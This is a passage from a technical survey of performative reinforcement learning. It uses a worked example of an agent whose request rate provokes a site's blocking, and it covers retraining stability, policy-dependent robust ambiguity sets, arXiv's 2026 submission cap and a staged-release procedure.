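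The other condition is a sufficiently large penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\|d\|_2^2$, subtracted from the return at each retraining. The penalty discourages policies that concentrate on a few actions, so a small change in the data causes only a small change in the next policy.

The blocked-requests example shows what such a penalty does. Let each retraining maximize $x(1-b)-\frac{\lambda}{2}x^2$ for the blocked share $b$ in the latest data. The next rate is then $(1-b)/\lambda$, or 1 if that is larger. Starting from $x=0.1$:

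| $\lambda$ | Where retraining leads | Return without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Stays at 1 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | Alternates between 1 and 0.5 | 0.20 and 0.30 |
| 1 | Approaches 0.556 | 0.309 |
| 4 | Approaches 0.208 | 0.174 |

With $\lambda=1$ the agent comes close to the best possible return of 0.3125, but this is mostly luck. The penalty happens to discourage fast sending by roughly as much as the site's reaction should, and the developers would have needed to know that reaction to pick the right $\lambda$. With a larger penalty, retraining still converges, but to a rate that is too low.

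The penalty in the theorem is far larger. For $S$ states, it requires

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}(2\epsilon_r+5S\epsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

With ten states, $\gamma=0.9$ and both sensitivities equal to 0.01, $\lambda$ must exceed about 2 million. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return cannot exceed 10, while the penalty is at least 2 million for an agent with five actions, so reward has almost no effect on the policy. Mandal and colleagues also bound the gap between the policy that retraining reaches and the performatively optimal one. The bound goes to zero as the environment becomes less sensitive, but for this small problem, ignoring constants, it falls below 10 only when the sensitivity is under about five billionths. They expect that closer analysis can improve these bounds. For now the theorems explain why mild reactions and strong regularization help, but they don't give numbers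 that a developer could use.

The experiments are more encouraging about ordinary penalties. A learning agent steered a figure across a grid with hazardous cells, and other agents could overrule its moves at a small cost. A parameter $\beta$ controlled how abruptly these other agents adjusted to the learner's latest policy. With a penalty weight of $\lambda=1$, retraining failed to converge when the response was very abrupt ($\beta=200$). With a smoother response ($\beta=10$), retraining converged once $\lambda$ was large enough, and larger values sped it up. Small gradient steps also worked in place of full retraining, but large steps diverged.

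### Reactions that take time

The environment map assumes that the environment responds to a policy immediately and that earlier policies have no effect on the response. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that in the basic setting, the environment always reacts to a policy as if it were the first one deployed. But users of a real service need time to change their habits, and a site may tighten its rules in steps.

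This can make a pilot's results misleading. Suppose the site tracks each agent separately, starts by blocking 8% of its requests, and each day closes a tenth of the gap between its current blocked share and $0.8x$. On the first day, an agent at full speed earns 0.85 and an agent at $x=0.625$ earns 0.55. The full-speed agent earns more on each of the first 13 days, and its total earnings stay higher for 35 days. A month-long comparison would therefore favor full speed, even though it earns only 0.20 in the long run, compared with 0.3125 for the slower policy.

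In *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024) let each round's environment depend on the deployed policy and the previous environment. If the dependence on the previous environment is weak enough, keeping the same policy in place leads to a limiting MDP that does not depend on the starting environment. They call a policy stable if it is optimal in the limiting MDP it produces.

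The paper compares three ways to retrain. Repeated retraining computes a new policy every round. Delayed repeated retraining keeps each policy in place for several rounds so that the environment can adjust before the next update. Mixed delayed repeated retraining, which the paper introduces, also waits but trains on samples from all of those rounds instead of only the latest.

Let $c$ measure how strongly the environment depends on its previous version, from 0 for not at all to nearly 1 for very slow change. If the learner observes each environment exactly and uses enough regularization, repeated retraining gets within a distance $\delta$ of the stable occupancy measure after

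$$\frac{\ln\!\big(\big(\frac{2}{1-\gamma}+(1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{SA}\big)/\delta\big)}{\ln(2/(1+c))}$$

rounds. With ten states, five actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\delta=0.1$, this is 21 rounds for $c=0.5$, 116 for $c=0.9$ and nearly 1,200 for $c=0.99$. Slow environments need many retrainings because each dataset describes an environment that is still moving.

Waiting has an advantage when the environment depends only weakly on the current policy, because it then needs less regularization and can get closer to the original objective. Mixing the samples reduces the data needed per round. With $c=0.9$, five rounds per policy and one permissible setting of the method's weights, it needs about 28% as many samples. In simulations, mixing converged significantly faster than the other two methods. All three are still designed to find a stable policy. In the blocked-requests example, the agent would settle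 at full speed unless the penalty happened to slow it down.

If the developers can measure the site's current blocked share, they can also return to state augmentation and treat that share as the state of a slower MDP, in which each step is a day and the action is the day's sending rate. Planning in this MDP accounts for the delayed harm from fast sending. To plan this way, they need to know how the share changes from day to day, which they can learn only by varying the rate.

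### Looking for the optimum

Varying the policy on purpose is also the idea behind a method for reaching the performative optimum. Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, object that earlier work settled for stable policies even though these can fall short of the optimum by a fixed amount. Each step of their algorithm does the following:

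1. Choose a random direction in which to change the current policy slightly.
2. Evaluate the policy shifted in that direction and the policy shifted the opposite way, each in the environment that it induces.
3. Divide the difference in return by the size of the shift, and average over many directions to estimate the slope of $R(\pi,P_\pi)$.
4. Move the policy part of the way toward the best one according to that slope.

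In the blocked-requests example, there is only one direction to test. At $x=0.1$, the developers would try 0.15 and 0.05, which earn 0.132 and 0.048. The slope is 0.84, so they raise the rate. At 0.625, they would try 0.675 and 0.575. Both earn 0.3105, so the slope is zero and the search stops at the optimum. Retraining fails because it estimates the slope with the blocked share held fixed, which is positive at every rate.

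A search like this can stop at a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall. Chen and Huang rule this out with a regularizer that rewards randomness in the policy. If the regularizer is strong compared with the environment's reaction, the reaction is smooth and the agent visits every state often enough, then any policy that no small change can improve is optimal. Their algorithm is the first proved to reach the performative optimum in polynomial time. However, it optimizes the regularized objective, so some of the agent's randomness comes from the regularizer rather than the task.

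To get within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, the algorithm needs on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ policy evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Before constants, that is 10,000 evaluations for an error of 0.1 and 100 million for an error of 0.01. Each evaluation has to use the environment that results from one particular policy. This may be feasible with a good simulator of the site's reaction. On a live service that adjusts over several weeks, even a hundred evaluations in sequence would take years.

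Structural knowledge can greatly reduce the number of deployments needed. Developers who know that the blocked share is proportional to the rate need one deployment to find the factor 0.8 and a second, at a different rate, to check the assumption. They can do this because they see more than the agent's return. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that, for predictive models, a deployment also reveals data from the environment it produced. Developers who can describe the environment's reaction with two or three parameters should estimate those first and reserve a general search for reactions that nobody can describe.

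### Reactions that are not smooth

All of these guarantees require the environment to respond gradually to changes in the policy. This condition fails when an operator bans every agent above a threshold or a competitor switches strategy. In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) studies what can still be guaranteed when the map from policy to environment is arbitrary.

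Suppose the site in the earlier request-format problem now examines the deployed policy and rejects whichever format it uses more, or the old format if there is a tie. An agent that always sends the old format earns 0, and its data show that the new format works. Retraining switches it to the new format, which the site then rejects, and the cycle continues forever. No policy is stable, because the site always rejects a format the agent uses at least half the time, and retraining shifts the agent away from it.

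Mixing policies helps here. Suppose the developers keep two policies, one that uses the old format for 51% of requests and another that uses it for 49%, and pick one at random for each episode. The site rejects the old format in the first case and the new one in the second, so the agent succeeds 49% of the time. Any fixed policy would have succeeded 50% of the time against the same rejections. The mixture is therefore within one percentage point of being stable, and the developers can make the difference as small as they like by moving both percentages closer to 50%.

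Mandal's definition of global stability generalizes this comparison. For a mixture $\mu$, the global gap is

$$\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb E_{\pi\sim\mu}\big[R(\pi',P_\pi)\big]-\mathbb E_{\pi\sim\mu}\big[R(\pi,P_\pi)\big],$$

the most that a single alternative policy could have gained in the environments that the deployed policies produced. Local stability is weaker. It considers how much an agent would gain by changing its actions in the states that the deployed policies actually visit, if it then continued as before.

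Mandal proves that a simple learning rule reduces the local gap for any environment map, even a discontinuous one. After each deployment, the rule raises the probability of actions that did well in each state, with more weight on states the agent visited often. The final mixture gives equal weight to all $T$ deployed policies, and its local gap is at most

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{S\ln A}{2T}} .$$

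The gap shrinks slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$. With ten states, five actions and $\gamma=0.9$, the bound falls to 1, a tenth of the largest possible return, after about 80,000 deployments.

Global stability can be impossible, as Mandal's survival chain demonstrates. An agent has to pass $H$ stages in a row to reach a lasting reward. Of two actions, one is always safe and the other ends the run with probability $2\epsilon$. Which one is safe depends on the environment, and the environment map selects the version in which the deployed policy survives less often. Every mixture of policies then has a global gap of at least

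$$\frac{1}{16}\cdot\frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}\,\min\{1,\epsilon^2H^2\}\qquad\text{for } H\ge 2,$$

although the local gap can be brought to zero.

The request-format problem becomes this chain if a task needs two accepted requests and a single rejection ends it. Suppose the agent uses the old format with probability $y_1$ for the first request and $y_2$ for the second. Its worst-case success probability is the smaller of $y_1y_2$ and $(1-y_1)(1-y_2)$, which is at most 1/4. But in any mixture, the site accepts one of the two formats in at least half of the episodes, so an agent that always used that format would succeed at least half the time. The gap is therefore at least 1/4. The gain comes from changing the format of both requests together. Changing only one gains almost nothing against the near-even mixture, so the local gap is close to zero.

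The alternative policy benefits from the site's reactions to a different policy, so this gap doesn't measure lost return. If the agent switched to the old format for good, the site would reject it and the agent would earn 0. The near-even mixture already earns close to 1/4, the most that any policy can earn. The gap does predict trouble with retraining, because switching will always look better in the logs but will fail as soon as the developers make the switch.

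Mandal restores approximate global stability with an assumption that resembles an ambiguity set. Every row of every induced kernel must lie within an L1 distance $\epsilon_P$ of the same row in one reference kernel. This is the containment condition from the lower-bound argument, applied to an L1 ball. A version of the learning rule then brings the global gap down to a floor of

$$\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

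At $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon_P=0.01$ the floor is 9, nearly the largest possible return of 10, so the guarantee means little unless the environment barely reacts. Mandal also proves a lower bound of $\gamma\epsilon_P/(8(1-\gamma))$, about 0.011 here, for learners that see only their own trajectories. The proof assumes a limited number of trajectories, at most about 8,300 for a problem with 20 actions. With unlimited data, the survival chain still rules out a gap of zero, but the lower bound it gives is proportional to $\epsilon_P^2$ and therefore much smaller.

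The results also assume that the environment responds to the policy drawn for each episode. A site that responds to a month of traffic is responding to the whole mixture, in which both formats are about equally common, and its response may be quite different.

### A reaction to many users at once

Documented reactions to AI use rarely fit a model in which one policy produces one response. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a server where researchers post papers before publication, began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains the change on arXiv's behalf. Submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 submissions produced almost 9,000 support tickets. Before AI tools, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could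 write independent papers, and moderators restricted the few who went well beyond it.

Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a relatively small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate amount of the moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026). As a result, other authors' papers can wait days or weeks. The cap still applies to everyone, including a researcher who writes three papers in a month without AI.

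For an agent that prepares and submits papers, the cap changes the kernel. A third submission in the same month used to reach a moderator and now breaks the limit. Logs from ordinary users up to September would contain no such refusal, so a radius based on them would be misleading, as it would be with data gathered at $x=0.1$. But no single developer's policy caused the cap, since arXiv would almost certainly have introduced the same rule if one developer's agent had submitted half as often. For that developer, the environment map is nearly flat and the cap is an outside change, like a new software release. The cap is a reaction to users' own behavior only when all users of AI tools are taken together.

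*Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) describes the cases in between for predictive models, treating each round's data as a blend of two parts. One part responds to the deployed model, and the other changes for outside reasons. The outside part's share is a weight between 0 and 1 that may differ from round to round. When that share is large, retraining is more likely to settle, because the model has less influence on its own data. But if the outside part changes quickly, the retrained model is always behind.

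The same split applies to the blocked requests. Suppose a developer's agents account for a share $s$ of the site's traffic, everyone else sends at full speed, and the site blocks a share of all requests equal to 0.8 times the average rate. The developer's return is

$$x\big(1-0.8\,(s\,x+1-s)\big).$$

For a developer with half of the traffic, the best rate is 0.75, which earns 0.225 instead of the 0.20 available at full speed. For a developer with a quarter or less, the best rate is 1, because slowing down mostly benefits other people's agents. If every developer reasons this way, each earns 0.20, whereas each would earn 0.3125 if they all sent at 0.625. Kehrenberg and colleagues' example of a navigation system has the same structure. One driver who takes the recommended road does not congest it, but the company that sends the same recommendation to everyone leaving a concert does. A developer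 should therefore calculate the effect of all the copies it runs rather than the effect of a single agent.

A rule like arXiv's is easy to model once it is in force, because the agent's state needs only two more numbers: the papers submitted this month and the submissions still active. Predicting the next rule is harder. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap, and Gault lists three earlier restrictions within about a year: an end to review articles and position papers in computer science, an endorsement requirement for new authors, and one-year bans for people who submit careless AI-written work. Submissions also kept growing despite the cap, and Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 in October. A limit per person does not restrain a total that can also grow through new submitters, so developers of such an agent have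 good reason to expect further rule changes, including some that cannot be modeled by adding counts to the state.

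## Sets that change with the agent's policy

In the blocked-requests example, a fixed ambiguity set failed because the adversary could block as many requests from a slow agent as from a fast one. Developers can fix this by giving each policy $\pi$ its own set $\mathcal P(\pi)$ and solving

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P(\pi)}R(\pi,P).$$

The agent earns at least the computed value if the set for the deployed policy contains $P_\pi$, the kernel this policy actually produces. Errors in the sets for other policies don't affect that guarantee, although they may lead the planner to miss a better policy.

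### A ball around each predicted environment

Developers who can predict the reaction to every policy can put a ball around each prediction:

$$\mathcal P(\pi)=\{P:\ D(P,\hat P_\pi)\le\rho\}.$$

Here $\hat P_\pi$ is the predicted kernel and $D$ is a distance such as total variation. Suppose the developers predict that the site will block a share $0.8x$ of requests sent at rate $x$, and allow for an error of 0.1. The worst-case return is $x(0.9-0.8x)$, so the planner picks $x=0.56$ and guarantees a return of at least 0.253.

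The prediction requires a model of the environment map. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that estimating this model from samples adds error, which the radius has to cover.

### A set of environment maps

Developers can also list the maps they consider plausible. Let $\mathcal M$ be a set of maps $m$, each of which assigns a kernel $m(\pi)$ to every policy. The planner then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{m\in\mathcal M}R(\pi,m(\pi)).$$

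Suppose the developers believe that the blocked share is proportional to the rate but don't know the slope. About 700 requests at $x=0.1$ would put the share between 0.06 and 0.10 with 95% confidence, so the slope lies between 0.6 and 1.0. A slope of 1.0 is the worst case at every rate and gives a return of $x(1-x)$, so the planner picks $x=0.5$, which guarantees a return of 0.25.

For a single deployment, the planner would reach the same answer with a separate range for each rate, from $0.6x$ to $x$, because only the range for the deployed rate affects the guarantee. The shared slope helps with the next deployment. If the site blocks 16% of requests at $x=0.2$, the developers can infer a slope of about 0.8 at every rate. With separate ranges, they could not infer anything about $x=0.5$ from that observation.

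### A radius that grows with the change in policy

Often developers know the environment only under the policy $\pi_0$ that they already run. They can center the set on that environment and widen it as the new policy moves away from $\pi_0$:

$$\mathcal P(\pi)=\{P:\ D(P,\hat P_{\pi_0})\le\rho_0+L\,d(\pi,\pi_0)\}.$$

The radius $\rho_0$ covers estimation error, $d$ measures the difference between policies, and $L$ limits how fast the environment can change with the policy, like the sensitivity bounds in the previous section. If both bounds hold, $P_\pi$ lies within $L\,d(\pi,\pi_0)$ of $P_{\pi_0}$, which lies within $\rho_0$ of its estimate, so the set contains $P_\pi$. As with the earlier allowance for shift, KL radii can't be added this way.

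Suppose the developers run the agent at $x=0.1$, precisely measure a blocked share of 0.08, and know only that the slope never exceeds 1. At a higher rate, the site blocks at most $0.08+(x-0.1)=x-0.02$. The worst-case return is $x(1.02-x)$, so the planner picks $x=0.51$ and guarantees a return of at least 0.26.

| What the developers assume | Rate chosen | Guaranteed return | Actual return if the share is $0.8x$ |
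|---|---|---|---|
| Share between 0 and 0.8 at every rate | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Share within 0.1 of $0.8x$ | 0.56 | 0.253 | 0.309 |
| Share proportional to rate, slope 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.300 |
| Share 0.08 at $x=0.1$, slope at most 1 | 0.51 | 0.260 | 0.302 |

The comparison favors the fixed set in the first row, because that set assumes the share never exceeds 0.8. If the slope can be as high as 1, a fixed set has to include a share of 1 and provides no guarantee.

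### Learning from more than the return

The growing radius uses the observed blocked share, which is more informative than the return. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) makes this point for predictive models. After deploying a model, its developers see samples from the data distribution it produced, so they can calculate how any other model would have done on the same data. To predict how that other model would do if deployed, they then need to allow only for how its deployment would change the data.

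Suppose the developers of the sending agent had recorded only its return of 0.092 at $x=0.1$. Per unit change in the rate, the return could fall by up to 1 because the agent sends a different number of requests, and by up to 1 more because the site blocks a different share. Their best lower bound on the return at another rate $x$ would be $0.092-2|x-0.1|$, which is highest at 0.1, so they would have reason to stay there. Knowing the blocked share, they can calculate the direct effect of sending a different number of requests exactly and justify moving to 0.51.

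The same data can rule policies out. No rate below 0.26 can earn 0.26, even if the site blocks nothing, so the developers never need to try one. Jagadeesan and colleagues turn such bounds into an algorithm that explores only models that might still be best. Its regret over $T$ deployments, here the total extra expected loss compared with deploying the best model every time, grows no faster than roughly

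$$\sqrt T+T^{\frac{q+1}{q+2}}(L_z\epsilon)^{\frac{q}{q+2}},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model, $L_z$ is how fast the loss can change with the data, and $q$ reflects how many models are nearly optimal. When the data do not react, only $\sqrt T$ remains.

The developers still have to supply a sensitivity bound. *Parameter-Free Algorithms for Performative Regret Minimization under Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) gives algorithms that run without one, although their performance guarantees depend on the true sensitivity.

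### Robust methods for predictive models

Most research that combines robustness with policy-dependent environments concerns one-shot prediction. For example, a bank scores a loan applicant once, and no sequence of states follows. A "distribution map" replaces the environment map and assigns a data distribution $\mathcal D(\theta)$ to each model $\theta$. The aim is to minimize risk, the expected loss $\ell$.

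Xue and Sun (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction*, surround a nominal map with all maps that stay within a KL radius of it at every model:

$$\mathcal U(\mathcal D)=\{\tilde{\mathcal D}:\ \mathrm{KL}(\tilde{\mathcal D}(\theta)\,\|\,\mathcal D(\theta))\le\rho\ \text{ for all }\theta\}.$$

If the true map is in this set, the worst-case risk is an upper bound on the true risk of every model. The worst case over infinitely many maps reduces to a search over one number $\mu$:

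$$\inf_{\mu\ge0}\Big\{\mu\log\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\big[e^{\ell(Z;\theta)/\mu}\big]+\mu\rho\Big\}.$$

The exponential gives large losses extra weight. The algorithm alternates between choosing $\mu$ and choosing the model. Existing methods can solve the second step because it is an ordinary performative problem with a transformed loss.

The guarantee for the chosen model requires the ball to contain the true distribution only at that model. One can therefore list plausible maps from models to distributions and look for the smallest radius that works for all of them. A radius works if, at the solution it produces, the ball contains the distribution given by each map. This way of choosing the radius is also useful beyond prediction.

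In the blocked-requests example, a ball around $0.8x$ needs a radius of 0.2 to cover slopes from 0.6 to 1.0 at every rate, and the planner then guarantees only 0.20. But the error at rate $x$ is at most $0.2x$, so a smaller radius is enough at lower rates. With a radius of 0.111, the planner picks $x=0.556$, where the error is at most 0.111. The guarantee rises to 0.247, nearly as high as with the set of maps.

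Xue and Sun tested their approach in three settings. In the first, borrowers changed some of their financial features to get a better credit score, and the developers misjudged how strongly borrowers would react. The robust model reduced the worst-case risk, and it helped more when the possible misjudgment was larger. In the second, the developers had measured the reaction for only two of nine features and assumed the other seven were fixed. The ordinary model did better when that assumption was correct, and the robust one did better when it was moderately or badly wrong. In the third, which used synthetic data, robustness narrowed the gap in risk between a majority and a minority group but raised the overall risk.

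Because the set uses KL balls, it cannot represent a reaction that the nominal map rules out, such as a first ban.

### Robust retraining

Xue and Sun look for the best model after the data react, which requires a model of the reaction. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Performative Optimization*, instead retrain against an ambiguity set $\mathcal B$ around the latest data:

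$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q\in\mathcal B(\hat{\mathcal D}(\theta_t))}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(z,\theta)].$$

For some losses and Wasserstein balls, this is the same as adding a penalty proportional to the squared size of the model's parameters. The penalty also steadies retraining. Let $\epsilon$ be the sensitivity of the data, $\beta$ a limit on how fast the gradient of the loss changes, $\gamma$ the curvature of the loss, and $\kappa$ the curvature added by the penalty. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most

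$$\frac{\epsilon\beta}{\gamma+\kappa}.$$

With $\epsilon=0.5$, $\beta=1$ and $\gamma=0.4$, this factor is 1.25 without the penalty, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Adding the penalty with $\kappa=0.6$ lowers the factor to 0.5. In a simulated credit-scoring test with 200 training cases, robust retraining converged faster than ordinary retraining. On new cases, it had little advantage when borrowers reacted weakly and a consistent advantage when they reacted strongly. When borrowers reacted too strongly, robust retraining diverged.

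Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, let the size of the set depend on the model too. Their starting point is a Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho(\theta)$ around the data that model $\theta$ produces. To make the problem easier to solve, they replace the hard limit with a price $\lambda(\theta)$ on moving the data:

$$\sup_P\ \Big\{\mathbb E_{\xi\sim P}[\ell(\theta,\xi)]-\lambda(\theta)\,W(P,\hat P(\theta))\Big\},$$

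where $W$ is the squared Wasserstein distance with $q=2$. A high price corresponds to a small set. The convergence theorems make five assumptions:

- The data distribution changes at most in proportion to the change in the model.
- The loss is strongly convex in the model's parameters, so it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount.
- The gradients of the loss change smoothly.
- The price stays between two positive limits and varies smoothly, without canceling the curvature of the loss.
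- Each data point has a single worst displacement. For many losses, including the logistic loss in the experiments, this requires a high price and therefore a fairly small set.

If the reaction is also weak enough, repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model, and so does a version that takes small gradient steps. When a program finds the worst displacements only approximately, the process ends near that model. The stable model's extra risk, compared with the robust optimum, is at most proportional to $\epsilon^2$.

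In a credit-scoring simulation, borrowers could manipulate three features. Retraining settled within 20 rounds at all four sensitivities tested. Ordinary training was more accurate when borrowers didn't react, but both the Wasserstein method and a KL method were more accurate after deployment when they did.

The experiments are weak evidence for varying the size of the set. In one, the penalty was $30+0.1\|\theta\|^2$, which gives models with larger weights a smaller set. But larger weights lead to more manipulation in this simulation, so a planner who wants more caution after a larger reaction would need a larger set. In another, the coefficient on $\|\theta\|^2$ was $10^{-7}$, so the penalty was almost constant. The credit tests in all three projects also start from the same public dataset and assume that borrowers shift their features in proportion to the model's weights, which is much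 simpler than how a site operator or a competitor behaves.

Robust retraining is shortsighted, like ordinary retraining, because the planner treats the set as fixed within each calculation even though the set moves between deployments. Suppose the developers of the sending agent add a margin of 0.1 to the latest blocked share $b$ and maximize $x(1-b-0.1)$. The planner picks full speed both when $b=0.08$ and when $b=0.8$, and the agent earns 0.20.

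### Corrupted data in sequential problems

For agents that take many steps, the closest work on retraining deals with bad data rather than uncertain reactions. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) assumes that an attacker can replace the rewards and next states in a fraction $\epsilon$ of the records with anything. Fake accounts could do this to a recommendation system, for example.

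The method retrains after every deployment but replaces ordinary averages of reward-related quantities with trimmed ones. For each quantity, it finds the median, keeps the fraction $1-\epsilon$ of values closest to it, and averages those. Suppose an agent succeeds on 59.2% of requests, and an attacker changes the reward to 100 in 10 of 1,000 records. The ordinary average rises to about 1.59, while the trimmed average discards the ten false values and stays at 0.592. If the attacker instead writes ordinary-looking successes, they can move the trimmed average by only about one percentage point.

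Pollatos and colleagues prove that retraining ends near a performatively stable policy. The part of the error due to corruption grows in proportion to $\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the corrupted share of the data, so cutting that share from 4% to 1% halves this part of the error. The proof also requires a limit on how strongly the environment reacts, a large regularization penalty, and data on every action in every state.

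The experiment used an 8-by-8 grid where the reward in each cell depended on how often the deployed policy visited it. With 1% corruption, larger false rewards made ordinary retraining swing more widely but hardly affected the trimmed version. Both methods did worse as the corrupted share increased. Movement on the grid did not depend on the policy, so the experiment does not test the method when the transition kernel also reacts to the policy.

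Trimming improves the estimate at the center of a set, but it doesn't protect against a different reaction to the next policy, so developers still need the radius.

### Robust planning when the kernel depends on the policy

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to joining robust MDPs with policy-dependent kernels. They study several agents that act at once in a shared environment. For agent $i$, they average the nominal kernel over what the other agents do and put a ball around the result:

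$$\mathcal P_i(\pi)=\prod_{h,s,a_i}\Big\{P:\ D\big(P,\ \mathbb E_{a_{-i}\sim\pi}[P^0_h(s,a_i,a_{-i})]\big)\le\sigma_i\Big\}.$$

Here $h$ is the time step, $P^0$ is the nominal kernel, $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions and $\sigma_i$ is the radius. For example, a server might answer 90% of calls when idle and 50% when another agent is using it. The center is then 70% if that agent uses the server half the time and 50% if it uses the server all the time.

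When the other agents' policies are fixed, each agent faces an ordinary sa-rectangular problem. Shi and colleagues prove that a robust Nash equilibrium exists, in which no agent can improve its worst case by changing only its own policy. They also give an algorithm that learns a weaker kind of equilibrium, using a number of samples that grows with the sum of the agents' action counts rather than their product. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is about 9.8 million. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) uses the same sets for problems with very many states.

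However, each agent treats the others' policies as fixed when it looks for a better policy of its own. It does not anticipate how they will respond, so the equilibrium resembles a stable policy more than a performatively optimal one.

| Work | Decisions | What the method handles | Result it seeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xue and Sun | One-shot | Wrong distribution map | Robust optimum |
| Jia and colleagues | One-shot | Uncertain data after each deployment | Robust stable model |
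| Wang and colleagues | One-shot | The same, with a set size that can vary | Robust stable model |
| Pollatos and colleagues | Sequential | Corrupted records | Approximately stable policy |
| Shi and colleagues | Sequential, several agents | Uncertain kernel around other agents' behavior | Robust equilibrium |

There appears to be no published method for finding a single agent's best policy when the ambiguity set of its robust MDP depends on that policy. Evaluating a given policy is easier, because fixing $\pi$ also fixes $\mathcal P(\pi)$. If that set is rectangular, robust dynamic programming computes the worst-case return as before. Developers with a few dozen candidate policies can evaluate them all and pick the best.

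Searching over all policies is harder because changing the action in one state can change the sets in every other state, so the planner can no longer improve the policy one state at a time. Mixing policies also becomes less predictable. With a fixed kernel, one can construct a policy whose visits to states and actions are any chosen average of two other policies' visits. When the kernel depends on the policy, Chen and Huang have to add an error term to this average.

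### Releasing the agent in stages

Even without a general algorithm, developers can apply the growing radius to a real release. A sensible procedure would be the following.

1. **Measure the change in the quantity that provokes the reaction.** If a site reacts to total traffic, releasing a full-speed agent to a few users is a poor test. Suppose a developer produces all of the traffic, and 5% of its copies send at full speed while the rest send at 0.1. The average rate is 0.145, the site blocks 11.6%, and the fast copies earn 0.884. After a full release they would earn 0.20. The developers should instead raise the average rate in steps.
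2. **Set the bound before looking at the result.** Published rate limits, past rule changes and the operator's own statements are all evidence about $L$. The bound may also have to grow with the product. Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest that the sensitivity of a traffic app is roughly proportional to its number of users.
3. **Predict the next stage.** From $x=0.1$, with a slope of at most 1, the site should block no more than 18% of requests at $x=0.2$.
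4. **Wait for the reaction to settle, then estimate it.** The developers should keep the policy fixed during this time. Otherwise they cannot tell which version caused the change.
5. **Watch for transitions outside the set.** With 1,000 requests a day and a true share of 18%, a daily alarm at 20% goes off falsely about one day in 20. Over 30 days, at least one false alarm is nearly 80% likely. Raising the threshold to 21.6% brings that down to about 5%. A site that really blocked 25% would still set it off on the first day about 99% of the time. A reply of a kind missing from the model, such as a new demand for identity checks, should stop the release at once.
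6. **Widen the set before a larger change.** If the site blocks 16% at $x=0.2$, the limit for $x=0.52$ is $0.16+0.32=0.48$. The planner picks that rate and guarantees 0.27.
7. **If the environment leaves the set, go back.** The developers should return to the last rate that worked and revise $L$ before they try again. Widening only $\rho_0$ would treat a wrong assumption about the reaction as a measurement error.

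If the true slope is 0.8, repeating this calculation brings the agent to about $x=0.556$, where it earns 0.309. It stops short of the best rate, 0.625, because the planner always allows for a slope of 1 over the next increase. Developers who also have good evidence that the share is proportional to the rate can fit the slope from two stages and move to the best rate.

### Reactions that defeat staged release

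A ban can appear without warning. Suppose the site blocks $0.8x$ up to a rate of 0.4 and bans every agent above that rate. At rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the developers see exactly what they would see without the ban, but at 0.52 the agent earns nothing. Because the ban creates a jump at 0.4, no finite bound on the slope covers it.

The developers could add maps with a ban at any rate above the current one, but a robust planner at $x=0.1$ would then never move, and would earn 0.092 forever. If a ban's only harm is the loss of the agent's future return, moving straight to 0.51 is better on average unless a ban is about 70% likely. That calculation no longer applies if the ban also locks a customer's account. It would be better for the developers to ask the operator where the limit is, or to test with an account they don't mind losing.

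*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that randomizing over predictive models can be stable even when the environment reacts discontinuously. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that this depends on a convex loss, and gives a nonconvex loss for which every mixture of models has a stability gap of at least 1/4. Neither result identifies which policies would trigger a ban, and a stable mixture may still include some of them.

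Slow reactions can mislead developers during a staged release, just as they can during a short pilot. Suppose the developers move from $x=0.1$ to 0.51 and the site again closes a tenth of the remaining gap each day. The site blocks 25% of requests after a week, and takes 34 days to come within one percentage point of its final 41%. A line through the two readings available after a week has a slope of about 0.42. A planner using that line picks full speed with an expected return of 0.54, but the agent eventually earns 0.20. Developers who can't wait for the site to settle should model the daily adjustment and estimate where it will end.

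Going back to an earlier policy restores the earlier return only if the environment goes back too. Suppose the site responds to the higher rate with a permanent filter that blocks at least 40% of requests. Returning to $x=0.1$ now earns 0.06 instead of 0.092. The environment depends on the most aggressive policy so far, so the developers need to record the filter in the state and account for the future returns it would remove before they start the stage. Some effects never appear in the return, such as customers who leave or people who receive unwanted messages. A small trial can cause these too, so the developers first need evidence from simulations or agreements with the operator.

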